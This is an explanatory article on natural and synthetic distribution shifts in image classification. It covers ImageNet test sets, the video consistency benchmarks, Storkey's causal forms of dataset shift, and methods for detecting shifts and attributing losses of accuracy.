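# Consistency shifts and dataset shifts: testing machine learning models on naturally occurring changes in data

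## What natural distribution shifts are and how they are classified

A distribution shift is any difference between the probability distribution of a model's training data and that of the data people later test or use it on. Such shifts are common. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), an early book on the subject by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, describes a spam filter that takes a few years to build, by which time the spam has changed, and a camera company that writes pattern-recognition software for its own cameras and then wants to sell it for other makes. Accuracy often falls after a shift, by an amount that is hard to predict, so researchers build test sets that imitate the change. Some alter existing images, for instance by adding noise or simulated fog. A natural distribution shift is one that researchers test with unmodified data: new photographs, neighbouring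 frames of a video, or pictures chosen from the web because a model got them wrong.

### Training sets, test sets and ImageNet

Most of the work on natural shifts concerns image classifiers, programs that assign an image one label from a fixed list. Developers fit a classifier to a training set, a large collection of images with their correct labels. They then measure its accuracy on a test set of images not used in the fitting. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this the "one simple trick" the field depends on. Developers may use the training set however they like, and accuracy on the test set determines how the models rank.

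The ranking means something only under an assumption about where the images come from. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is an image and $y$ its correct label. What developers would like to know about a classifier $f$ is its error on fresh data from $\mathcal{D}$:

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[f(x) \neq y].$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody has a full description of $\mathcal{D}$. So they count mistakes on a test set $S$ of $n$ pairs and let the result stand in for it:

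$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}\,[f(x_i) \neq y_i],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The substitution is safe if $S$ is a random draw from $\mathcal{D}$ and if nobody has tuned the classifier on $S$. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, point out that essentially all empirical evaluation in machine learning rests on it. They also work out how much room it leaves for luck, which is not much. With 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval for the accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way. If a classifier does ten points worse on a new test set of that size, then either its developers had adapted it to the old test images or the new images come from a different distribution.

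Textbook methods also assume that the training set comes from $\mathcal{D}$. This is roughly true by construction for a benchmark made by splitting one dataset in two, but it is much less likely to be true of the spam filter.

ImageNet is the benchmark behind most of the evidence. In its standard form it has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, among them golden retriever, great white shark and minibus. Its makers gathered candidate pictures with search queries, on the photo-sharing site Flickr among other places, and paid online workers to check that each picture showed what the query asked for. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the classifier's first choice of label is correct. Top-5 accuracy is more forgiving and counts an answer as correct if the right label is anywhere among the first five choices. The gap between the two can be wide: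 the best ImageNet model that Recht and colleagues tested scored 83% on the first measure and 96% on the second. Plain "accuracy" below means top-1. (ImageNet's "test set", in most papers, is really its validation set, a portion that developers normally reserve for tuning. Most of them report results on it anyway, and the two names have become interchangeable.)

ResNet-50 is a neural network with 50 layers that classifies about 76% of ImageNet's test images correctly. Better models have existed for years, but researchers use ResNet-50 as a common reference point because it takes little compute to run and is widely available. They apply a new training method to a ResNet-50 and see what changes. In one case, described below, researchers also used it to choose the images for a test set.

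### Altered and unaltered images

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) classifies a shift as synthetic if someone modified existing images specifically to test robustness, and as natural if the test relies only on unmodified images.

The word "specifically" matters because some natural test sets do contain modified images. For one set, Taori and colleagues used copies saved with JPEG settings close to ImageNet's own, and for another they trimmed two pixels from every edge, as the set's creators had instructed. Neither step aims to make the images harder, so the test sets still count as natural. Natural test sets also don't have to contain photographs. ImageNet-Sketch consists of sketches, and ImageNet-R of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Both count as natural because nobody produced them by drawing on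 top of ImageNet photographs, and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) lists them as natural.

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a golden retriever. There are at least five ways to test whether it can do so again, and the first three do not alter any images.

In a consistency shift, a classifier labels one video frame, the anchor frame, correctly but gives a different answer for a nearby frame that a person would struggle to tell apart from it. For example, a dog may have moved its head slightly in the fraction of a second between the two frames. The test sets in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) take up to ten frames on either side of the anchor, or roughly 0.3 seconds each way. Human reviewers discarded any pair that did not look alike, including pairs in which a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face,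 was visible in only one frame.

A dataset shift occurs when the test data come from a new collection whose classes are compatible with those of the old one, such as a new photograph of a different golden retriever. The collectors may follow the original procedure as closely as they can, as Recht and colleagues did for their replacement test set, ImageNetV2. They may also depart from it, as with ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

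A third researcher downloads many dog photographs, runs ResNet-50 on all of them and keeps the ones it misclassifies. This would probably exclude a clear portrait on a lawn but may keep a retriever half hidden behind a sofa. Selecting images this way produces an adversarially filtered shift. Hendrycks and colleagues used this method in 2019 to build ImageNet-A, with images from sources including Flickr, DuckDuckGo and the wildlife site iNaturalist. "Adversarial" here describes only the selection, since the photographs themselves are not altered.

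The synthetic tests modify the original photograph. A corruption degrades it in a way that doesn't depend on the model, such as adding a random number to each pixel value, blurring the picture, or overlaying artificial fog. Taori and colleagues used 38 corruptions, most of them at several levels of severity. They also ran a synthetic test on restyled ImageNet pictures, which is less prominent in the literature.

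An adversarial perturbation is a change that a program computes to increase a particular model's error. For an image, the program works out which small adjustment to each pixel would most increase the error, changes the pixels slightly in that direction, and reduces any change that exceeds a fixed limit. Taori and colleagues repeated this procedure 100 times in their experiments. Under one of their limits, no colour value could change by more than 2/255 of its range, or two brightness levels out of 256, so a person would still see the same picture.

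### What gets compared with what

Each of these tests compares a model's accuracy on a standard test set $S_1$, written $\mathrm{acc}_1$, with its accuracy on a shifted test set $S_2$, written $\mathrm{acc}_2$. The category of a shift depends on the pair of sets, so the same images can belong to more than one category. For example, if $S_1$ contains the anchor frames of videos and $S_2$ their neighbouring frames, the comparison tests consistency. Taori and colleagues also used the anchor frames alone as $S_2$, with ImageNet images of the matching classes as $S_1$, which makes the comparison a dataset shift. Their seven natural shifts are two consistency shifts, four dataset shifts (ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and the anchor frames of two video collections) and ImageNet-A.

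A drop from $\mathrm{acc}_1$ to $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is a poor measure of a model's robustness if the second set has wrong labels or a different number of classes. Taori and colleagues therefore restricted $S_1$ to the classes that $S_2$ contains, and chose shifted sets whose labels people had checked. They reasoned that a perfectly robust classifier would then show no substantial gap. This has some support, since people achieve similar accuracy on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but it remains an assumption for test sets on which nobody has measured human accuracy.

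### Where the categories come from, and two meanings of "dataset shift"

The classification into consistency, dataset and adversarially filtered shifts is based on how researchers obtained the test images. It is sometimes confused with an older classification by Amos Storkey, who sorted shifts by their causes in the opening chapter of the 2009 book. His six forms range from a change in the inputs alone to a change in how they are measured.

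Shankar and colleagues supplied the video test sets, with 57,897 images in 3,139 groups of similar frames. Gu and colleagues had also measured classifiers on video in 2019, but without human review of the frames, so some of the errors they counted may have come from frames that really looked different. In 2020, Taori and colleagues ran 204 models under 213 test conditions, without introducing a new image collection. They named the three natural categories and proposed a measure called effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. Benjamin Recht, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar co-wrote the ImageNetV2 paper, the video paper and the 2020 comparison, so much of the vocabulary and early evidence comes from overlapping teams.

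Papers well outside that circle also distinguish natural from synthetic shifts. *Benefit of Structured Representations* (2026) uses "natural distribution shift" for a move from one collection of pet photographs to another, and for tissue slides from different hospitals. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) marks its test sets "N" for natural or "S" for synthetic. Usage can be loose, however, as the "N" label also covers the standard test set of CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images, which would be the unshifted set under the definitions above.

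"Dataset shift" is the term most likely to mislead. In the broad sense, the one Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues use, it means that the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and testing:

$$P_{\mathrm{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\mathrm{test}}(x, y).$$

Adding fog to every test image produces a dataset shift in this sense, but not in the narrower sense used by Taori and colleagues, who apply the term only to separately collected test sets with compatible classes. From here on, "dataset shift" has the narrow meaning, except in the discussion of Storkey's causes, and "distribution shift" is the general term.

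### The five kinds of test compared

| Kind of test | Are existing images altered? | Does the choice of test items depend on a model? | Can the change be specified mathematically? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency shift | No | Yes: the frame that counts is the worst one for the model under test | No |
| Dataset shift | No | No | No |
| Adversarially filtered shift | No | Yes: one chosen model filters the images, once | No: the filtering rule is exact, but the visual differences are not |
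| Corruption | Yes | No | Yes |
| Adversarial perturbation | Yes | Not the starting image, but the alteration depends on the model under test | Yes: by a limit on its size and a procedure for computing it |

The last column explains much of the appeal of synthetic tests. Anyone can apply the same blur to any image and know exactly what changed. No formula turns ImageNet into ObjectNet, so a researcher who wants another natural test set has to collect one.

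In a consistency test, the images that determine the score can differ from model to model. Reviewers fix which frames belong with each anchor, but pm-k accuracy counts a group as correct only if the model classifies every frame in it correctly. One classifier may misclassify a retriever in the third frame and another in the ninth, so both fail the group, but on different images. The shifted test set therefore doesn't come from a single distribution $\mathcal{D}'$, since each model in effect gets its own. Adversarial perturbations have the same property, and Shankar and colleagues note that the two measures become identical if one replaces the neighbouring frames with all images within a given distance of the anchor. ImageNet-A doesn't have this property. Its creators used ResNet-50 to choose the images, but every model since has been tested on the same ones.

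A ten-point drop in accuracy on the worst frame is not equivalent to a ten-point drop between two fixed test sets, because worst-frame accuracy can fall even when average accuracy is unchanged. Suppose a classifier errs on 3% of frames, anchors and neighbours alike, with each error independent of the others. Its average accuracy is 97% on both, but it is right on an anchor and all twenty of its neighbours only $0.97^{21}$ of the time, or about 53%. The effect is smaller in practice because errors on adjacent frames tend to occur together.

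## Identifying what caused a shift

The right way to repair a model whose accuracy has fallen depends on what changed, so knowing how researchers obtained the test set gives little guidance. Storkey's classification of shifts by cause, in the book by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, is more useful because he discusses remedies for each form. Here "dataset shift" has its broad sense, and $P_{\mathrm{tr}}(x,y)$ and $P_{\mathrm{te}}(x,y)$ are the joint distributions in training and testing.

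There are two ways to factorise a joint distribution:

$$P(x,y) = P(y\mid x)\,P(x) = P(x\mid y)\,P(y).$$

The joint distribution of $x$ and $y$ can be factored as $P(x)P(y\mid x)$ or $P(y)P(x\mid y)$. While the distribution stays the same, the choice is a matter of convenience. Once it changes, it matters which factorization follows the order of cause and effect. If $x$ causes $y$, an outside event can alter $P(x)$ and leave $P(y\mid x)$ unchanged. If $y$ causes $x$, a change in $P(y)$ will normally alter $P(y\mid x)$ too, so a classifier that has learned the old $P(y\mid x)$ no longer matches the data. Storkey therefore draws a causal diagram for each form of shift, with arrows from causes to effects and a darker node for whatever differs between training and testing.

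The first step in identifying what caused a shift is to establish whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. A radiologist would draw a different outline around a tumour on an edited scan, so the image causes the label. A diagnosis from a biopsy would stay the same, so they treat it as a cause of the image. The remaining questions are whether someone selected the data, whether the method of measurement changed, and whether the data come from several sources in varying proportions.

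In the table, $v$ is 1 for an item that entered the training set and 0 otherwise, $x_0$ is an underlying state that nobody observes directly, and $s$ is the item's source.

| Form | Causal diagram | Factorisation | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple covariate shift | $x \to y$ | $P(y\mid x)P(x)$ | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ |
| Prior probability shift | $y \to x$ | $P(x\mid y)P(y)$ | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ |
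| Sample selection bias | $x \to y$, and both $\to v$ | Training: $P(v{=}1\mid x,y)P(y\mid x)P(x)/P(v{=}1)$ | Selection operates in training only | The population, $P(y\mid x)P(x)$ |
| Imbalanced data | As above, but only $y \to v$ | Training: $P(v{=}1\mid y)P(x,y)/P(v{=}1)$ | Developers discard items from common classes | $P(x\mid y)$ |
| Domain shift | $x_0 \to y$ and $x_0 \to x$ | $P(y\mid x_0)P(x_0)$, with $x=f(x_0)$ | $f$ | $P(y\mid x_0)$ |
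| Source component shift (mixture variant) | $s \to x$ and $s \to y$ | $\sum_s P(x,y\mid s)P(s)$ | $P(s)$ | $P(x,y\mid s)$ |

### Covariate shift and importance weighting

"Covariates" is a statistical term for the inputs. Storkey's example is a model that predicts from someone's smoking habits whether they will have lung cancer in five years. If a government bans smoking in public, habits change, but the risk of any given habit does not. A model with the correct $P(y\mid x)$ therefore needs no adjustment. Its average error may still change, since the new population may include more or fewer people whose outcomes are hard to predict.

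This argument fails for a misspecified model, one from a family that doesn't contain the true relationship. Suppose the truth is $y = x^2$, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a developer fits a straight line. The least-squares line is $y = x - 1/6$. If all the test inputs lie between 0.8 and 1, a line fitted to that region alone, roughly $y = 1.8x - 0.807$, predicts better. At $x = 0.9$, where the truth is 0.81, the first line gives 0.73 and the second gives 0.813. The second line is far off at $x = 0$, where it gives $-0.81$, but that doesn't matter because no test inputs are there.

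Importance weighting is a general way to make this adjustment. It multiplies the loss on each training example by $w(x) = P_{\mathrm{te}}(x)/P_{\mathrm{tr}}(x)$. For a loss $\ell$,

$$\iint \ell(f(x),y)\,P(y\mid x)\,P_{\mathrm{te}}(x)\,dx\,dy = \iint w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\,P(y\mid x)\,P_{\mathrm{tr}}(x)\,dx\,dy.$$

The left side is the average test loss. The right side is an average over training data, so a developer can estimate it without test labels. In the straight-line example, the weight is 5 between 0.8 and 1, and zero elsewhere.

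Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed weighting the data to handle covariate shift in 2000. Storkey accepts that this helps but considers the gain computational, because a developer who weights the data is modelling one part of the range instead of all of it, and a sufficiently flexible model of the whole range would do as well. Several contributors discuss this in the book's closing chapter. Shimodaira agrees that a correct model needs no weights, but says that well-fitting models with a modest number of parameters are hard to find. Masashi Sugiyama argues that weights are essential for choosing between models, because the candidates include misspecified ones and ordinary cross-validation gives biased estimates of their error. Arthur Gretton reports that with plenty of data and careful cross-validation, the weights made little difference and sometimes made things worse.

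Later theory supports both unweighted and weighted fitting, under different conditions. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large set of problems with a correctly specified model, no algorithm beats unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor. It also proves that weighted fitting is optimal up to a constant factor under certain worst-case misspecification, provided the ratio $w(x)$ is bounded.

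Large weights reduce the effective sample size even when they are bounded. If 90% of the training photographs but only half the test photographs show daylight, each daylight picture gets a weight of about 0.56 and each night picture a weight of 5. A thousand such training photographs are equivalent to about 360 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. If the training set has no night pictures, reweighting cannot make up for their absence.

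Shai Ben-David raises a more basic objection in the same chapter. The exact same input rarely appears in both training and testing, and for photographs it almost never does, so assuming that $P(y\mid x)$ is fixed rules out almost nothing. All the training labels could be 1 and all the test labels 0, and a single labelling function would still fit both sets. The assumption is useful only if the labelling function is also restricted, for instance to be roughly linear.

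### Changes in class frequencies

In prior probability shift, the classes keep their appearance but change in frequency. Whether an email is spam influences its wording, so the natural factorisation is $P(x\mid y)P(y)$. A classifier's output already includes the training frequency of spam by way of Bayes' rule. If the frequency changes, the remedy is to divide out the old value, multiply in the new one and rescale:

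$$P_{\mathrm{te}}(y\mid x) = \frac{P_{\mathrm{tr}}(y\mid x)\,P_{\mathrm{te}}(y)/P_{\mathrm{tr}}(y)}{\sum_{y'}P_{\mathrm{tr}}(y'\mid x)\,P_{\mathrm{te}}(y')/P_{\mathrm{tr}}(y')}.$$

A classifier trained on mail that was 50% spam might give a message a spam probability of 0.8 in a mailbox where only 10% of messages are spam. Multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one gives $0.8 \times 0.1/0.5 = 0.16$ for spam and $0.2 \times 0.9/0.5 = 0.36$ for legitimate mail. The corrected spam probability is $0.16/(0.16+0.36)$, or about 0.31, so the message is probably legitimate.

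Often nobody knows the new frequency. Storkey starts with a prior distribution over possible frequencies, updates it on the unlabelled test inputs, and averages the predictions over the updated distribution. A cruder calculation shows how unlabelled mail can reveal the spam rate. If a filter flags 90% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, and it flags 13.5% of the new mail, then the spam rate is 10%, since $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.135$. This works only if spam and legitimate mail each look the way they did in training.

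With imbalanced data, developers cause the shift deliberately. When one class is rare, they may discard most of the common class so that training takes less computation. They know exactly how much they discarded, so they can correct the outputs with the formula above. Storkey notes that many skip the correction, sometimes because the uncorrected classifier appears to perform better. He explains that the uncorrected outputs contain an implicit judgement about how bad each kind of error is. In the spam example, an uncorrected output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.1. Deleting everything with an uncorrected output above 0.5 therefore makes sense only if letting a spam message through is nine times as bad as losing a real one. That preference would be strange for email, but perhaps sensible for a system that predicts emergencies.

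### Sample selection and regression to the mean

Sample selection bias arises when an item's chance of entering the training set depends on what it is. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$P_{\mathrm{tr}}(x,y) = P(x,y\mid v=1) = \frac{P(v=1\mid x,y)\,P(y\mid x)\,P(x)}{P(v=1)}.$$

(Equation 1.13 in the printed chapter omits the denominator. Without it the probabilities add up to $P(v=1)$, the selected share of the population, instead of 1.)

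If selection depends only on $x$, the result is covariate shift; if it depends only on $y$, the class frequencies change. Selection that depends on both is the difficult case because it can distort $P(y\mid x)$. Storkey's examples include street surveys, which tend to miss people with poor mobility, and handwriting datasets whose makers discard illegible characters, even though some characters are more likely than others to be illegible.

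He also treats regression to the mean as selection bias. Suppose every district in a country has an underlying rate of 50 cases of an illness a year, with random variation around it. A health ministry runs a campaign in the districts that recorded more than 60 cases. The next year those districts will average about 50, even if the campaign did nothing, because the ministry chose them partly for their bad luck. Here $v=1$ means "more than 60 cases last year", so selection depends on the quantity under study. To measure the campaign's effect, the ministry would have to randomly leave some high-count districts out of the campaign and compare the two groups. The filtering behind ImageNet-A raises a similar problem.

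The remedies depend on modelling the selection. For selection on $x$ alone, *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) describes training a second classifier to predict whether an item enters the sample ($v=1$) and weighting each item by $1/P(v=1\mid x)$. Lenders can do this because they keep the application forms of people they refused, although they never learn whether those people would have repaid. The method fails if a lender always refuses some type of applicant, since the probability is then zero. For selection that also depends on $y$, the classic method, by the economist James Heckman, assumes linear equations for the outcome and for selection, with correlated Gaussian errors. It adds a correction term from the selection equation to the outcome equation, but has little power when the same variables predict both selection and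 the outcome.

### Changes in measurement

In domain shift, the world stays the same but the measurements of it change. The label depends on an underlying $x_0$, and the model receives $x = f(x_0)$. Inflation is one of Storkey's examples, since the same price represents less value than it did ten years ago. $P(y\mid x_0)$ stays fixed while $P(y\mid x)$ changes. (The caption of figure 1.6 in the chapter has $P(y\mid x_0)$ twice, but the second must be $P(y\mid x)$.) An underexposed photograph of a white cat and a well-exposed photograph of a grey one could have nearly the same pixels, so the right answer to "what colour is this cat?" depends on the exposure.

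The remedy is to estimate the change in $f$ and undo it. Gamma correction does this for a camera's brightness curve, $x = x_0^{\gamma}$, where brightness ranges from 0 to 1. If the median pixel was 0.5 with the old camera and is 0.22 with the new one, a developer can infer that $\gamma$ is about 2.2, since $0.5^{2.2} \approx 0.22$, and raise every new pixel to the power $1/2.2$. This inference requires that both cameras photographed similar scenes. If the new camera's owner works at night, the correction would brighten pictures that should be dark.

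### Changes in the mix of sources

Storkey suspects that source component shift is the most common form of dataset shift. For example, a shop's stock may come from several factories in varying shares, and traffic on a university network depends on which students are in residence. In mixture component shift, one of three variants he distinguishes, each item comes from one source, which is often unrecorded, and the proportions of the sources, $P(s)$, change.

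Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of items from source A and 60% of items from source B. With 90% of items from A, its overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 91.5\%.$$

With equal shares it is

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.60 = 77.5\%.$$

Accuracy has fallen by 14 points, although the classifier is no worse on either source. The same arithmetic applies to classes. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, write a model's overall risk as the average of its per-class risks, weighted by class frequency. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that accuracy, one of the most common scores in medical imaging, can therefore differ substantially between a benchmark and a clinic with a different rate of disease.

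In factor component shift, several factors shape every item, and their strengths change:

$$P(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k \Phi_k(x,y)\Big).$$

The functions $\Phi_k$ stay fixed, the strengths $\alpha_k$ change, and $Z$ makes the total probability 1. In a model of house prices, distance from the railway station might matter less after a motorway opens. In mixing component shift, each measurement is already an average over sources, such as the response of a whole town to an advertisement. If the mix of groups in the town changes, the average changes too, even though each group responds as before.

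If the records include the source of each data point, the first step is to report accuracy separately for each source. Otherwise, someone has to infer the sources. Storkey gives a method for two sources when only one occurs in the test data. It alternates between estimating how likely each training point is to belong to each source and fitting a curve to each source, giving less weight to points whose source is uncertain. He points out that the sources are easiest to separate when their inputs don't overlap, but in that case a single model can treat them differently anyway.

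Selection bias can look much like source component shift in the data, and Storkey shows how to rewrite it in that form by treating items with equal chances of selection as one source. He still distinguishes the two because selection bias is a change in how people gather data, while source component shift is a change in what produces the data.

### Standard names

Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected the inconsistent definitions that researchers had given these terms. Most definitions of covariate shift required $P(y\mid x)$ to stay fixed, but one required it to change. They proposed reserving "covariate shift" for problems in which $x$ causes $y$, and "prior probability shift" for those in which $y$ causes $x$. They also added concept shift, which is missing from Storkey's list and covers changes in the relation between inputs and labels. If $x$ causes $y$, $P(y\mid x)$ changes while $P(x)$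 stays fixed; if $y$ causes $x$, $P(x\mid y)$ changes while $P(y)$ stays fixed. For example, a hospital might adopt a new grading scale for the same disease. They considered the problem impossible to solve with the methods of the time when both parts of the factorisation change at once.

They also treat selection bias as a cause of shift, not a type of shift. They name its varieties using terms from the statistics of missing data: missing completely at random (harmless), missing at random (selection depends only on $x$), missing at random-class (only on $y$) and missing not at random (on both).

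### Applying the forms to image test sets

Castro and colleagues adapted the scheme to medical images and gave the forms more descriptive names. Population shift is a change in the patients, prevalence shift is a change in how common a disease is, and annotation shift is a change in how people label the images. Manifestation shift is a change in how the disease itself looks in the body. Acquisition shift, which corresponds roughly to Storkey's domain shift, is a change in the scanner or its settings.

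A scheme that permits covariate shift only when $x$ causes $y$ is harder to apply to ordinary photographs. In ImageNet, for example, the direction of cause is unclear. The searches began with a class name, which suggests that $y$ came first, but the workers who checked each picture might have judged an edited version differently, which suggests that $x$ causes $y$. The scheme therefore doesn't determine what to call a change in such data.

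A re-collected test set is also likely to combine several forms of shift. Even ImageNetV2 could differ from the original in the mix of photographers (source component shift), in their cameras (domain shift) and in which pictures passed the human check (selection bias). Castro and colleagues list curated benchmarks as a typical case of selection on both image and label, which can create associations that don't exist in the population. ObjectNet's varied scenes change what the members of a class look like, so $P(x\mid y)$ differs, but one could equally describe them as a new mix of sources. We can't tell from accuracy alone which description is right.

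Specialists disagree even about how to classify the shift caused by a new scanner. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, calls it covariate shift, where a correct model needs no repair. That is reasonable if a doctor could read images from either machine without knowing which one produced them, but wrong if the same grey value indicates healthy tissue on one machine and diseased tissue on the other, as with the two cats.

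The causes also don't match the division into natural and synthetic shifts. Pictures get darker when a camera moves from a bright room to a dim one, and also when a program lowers the brightness of stored pictures. The function $f$ may be almost the same in both cases, but the first is a natural shift and the second is a synthetic corruption.

### Detecting a shift

Labels are usually scarce once a model is in use, so most detection methods compare inputs alone. A two-sample test estimates how often a difference as large as the observed one would occur if both samples came from the same distribution. Such tests work poorly on raw pixels. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of reducing each image to a few numbers before testing. Using the output probabilities of the classifier already in service, one per class, worked best.

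For each class, the method computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of that probability in the two samples. It then applies a Bonferroni correction for running several tests, so with ten classes and a 5% significance level, it detects a shift only if at least one class has a p-value of 0.5% or lower. On simulated shifts to two benchmarks of small images, the method detected 47% of shifts with 100 test images, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000.

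Detecting a shift gives little indication of whether it harms a model. Rabanser and colleagues split a set of photographs of objects by viewing angle and detected a clear shift that didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy. They even detected a shift in the original split of MNIST, a standard benchmark of handwritten digits, where the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. To judge whether a shift was harmful, they trained a second classifier to tell old images from new ones, had the most distinctively new images labelled, and checked the original model's accuracy on those.

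Methods that rely on a model's outputs also miss changes unrelated to the model's task. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) found that output-based tests detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. With 250 test exams, these tests detected 25% of scanner changes in mammography, while tests comparing general image features detected at least 80% with every trained feature extractor the researchers tried. Output-based tests were better at detecting changes in disease prevalence, so the researchers combined the two approaches.

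They then used the combination to identify the type of shift. Their program estimates the new prevalence, resamples the reference images to match it, and compares again. If the difference disappears, the cause was prevalence. If it persists, the images themselves have changed. With 1,000 test images, the program correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed ones. The researchers created these shifts by resampling real datasets, so shifts in a hospital's own data might be harder to identify. They warn that correcting for prevalence can badly damage a model's calibration if the real cause is a new scanner.

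Comparing unlabelled inputs cannot reveal a change in $P(y\mid x)$ if $P(x)$ stays the same. Storkey recommends getting at least a few labels from the new setting before relying on a model there. He also recommends keeping an unadjusted model among the candidates, because a method that allows for shift may do worse than an ordinary method when no shift has occurred.

### Attributing a loss of accuracy

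With labels from both settings, analysts can divide a drop in accuracy among its causes. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from the usual two steps, first changing the inputs from $P_{\mathrm{tr}}(x)$ to $P_{\mathrm{te}}(x)$ while keeping the old $P(y\mid x)$, then switching to the new $P(y\mid x)$. Its method then searches for subgroups with large drops in accuracy and for the variables that explain them, since an average can hide a severe decline in a small group.

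The share of the drop attributed to each change depends on the order in which the analyst applies the changes. In the example with sources A and B, suppose accuracy on B also falls from 60% to 50%, so overall accuracy drops 19 points, from 91.5% to 72.5%. If the analyst changes the mix first, the mix accounts for 14 points and the lower accuracy on B for 5. If the analyst changes accuracy on B first, it accounts for only 1 point and the mix for 18. Both calculations are correct, so an attribution means little unless the analyst states the order.

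For credit scoring, *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) tests first for a change in the composition of borrowers, then for covariate shift, and attributes any remaining deterioration to a changed relation between borrowers' features and their outcomes. The remainder also includes anything the earlier steps missed, so it is weaker evidence of a changed relation than a direct measurement would be. *TRACE* (2026) compares an old model with its retrained replacement on the original data. It bounds the change in error by terms for the covariate shift, the difference between the two models, and how well each generalises from its own training sample.

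*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) covers cases where labels are late or missing. A change in the population and a fault in the software that prepares the data can produce the same visible shift in the inputs. The method reproduces both kinds of change on older, labelled data, then estimates the model's current performance and how much performance fixing the fault would recover. In tests on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates.

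## Testing consistency across video frames

Two video frames a few hundredths of a second apart usually share a camera, a scene, a source and a correct label, so most of the causes on Storkey's list can hardly apply. If a classifier gets one frame right and the other wrong, the reason must be a change that a person would barely notice. Azulay and Weiss (2018) give an early example in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, where a network's score for the correct class fell abruptly when an otter in a video changed its posture very slightly. To find out how often this happens, Shankar and colleagues built two test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.

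### Building the two test sets

The frames come from ImageNet-Vid, a collection of short videos with labels on every frame, and Youtube-BB, a larger collection with one label per second. Both use broader classes than ImageNet, so the first step was to match their classes to ImageNet's. WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, places "golden retriever" below "dog", so a classifier that answers "golden retriever" is right if the frame's label is "dog". The 30 classes of ImageNet-Vid cover 293 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes in this way, and 22 classes of Youtube-BB cover 229. This matching makes the test more lenient, because a classifier can switch from one breed of dog to another between frames without penalty.

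The researchers then picked one random anchor frame from each video and took the ten frames before it and the ten after it as candidates. Anchors near the start or end of a video had fewer candidates. A camera can swing round in a third of a second, so some candidates looked nothing like their anchor. Four expert annotators therefore reviewed them all.

Youtube-BB gives each frame a single class even when several objects are visible, so the annotators first added missing labels to its anchors. For both collections, they then compared an anchor with one neighbour at a time and recorded whether the label was correct and whether the two frames looked similar. They did not watch the frames in sequence, because people who do so can miss large changes, an effect called change blindness. Finally, they jointly reviewed every frame that any of them had marked as dissimilar, mislabelled or unsure.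 A frame counted as similar only if a strict majority agreed.

| | ImageNet-Vid-Robust | YTBB-Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors reviewed | 1,314 | 2,467 |
| Anchors kept | 1,109 (84%) | 2,030 (82%) |
| Kept anchors with corrected labels | Step not needed | 834 (41%) |
| Frame pairs reviewed | 26,029 | 45,631 |
| Frame pairs kept | 21,070 (81%) | 36,827 (81%) |

In total, the annotators rejected about 19% of 71,660 pairs, which left a median of 20 similar frames per anchor.

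### The pm-k measure

The "pm" in pm-k stands for "plus or minus". Let $a_1,\dots,a_N$ be the anchors, $y_i$ the correct label of $a_i$, and $\mathcal{N}_k(a_i)$ the frames within $k$ of the anchor that the annotators judged similar to it. Then

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{pm}k} = \frac{\#\{\,i : f(b)=y_i \text{ for every } b\in\mathcal{N}_k(a_i)\,\}}{N}.$$

In other words, each anchor's worst frame decides whether the anchor counts.

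The adversarial version of this measure replaces $\mathcal{N}_k(a_i)$ with an $\ell_p$ ball, meaning all images $b$ with $\lVert b-a_i\rVert_p \le \varepsilon$. For $\ell_\infty$, the distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel value. A tester can run a classifier on all twenty neighbours of an anchor and find the exact worst case. A ball contains too many images to test them all, so an attack finds some errors and may miss others.

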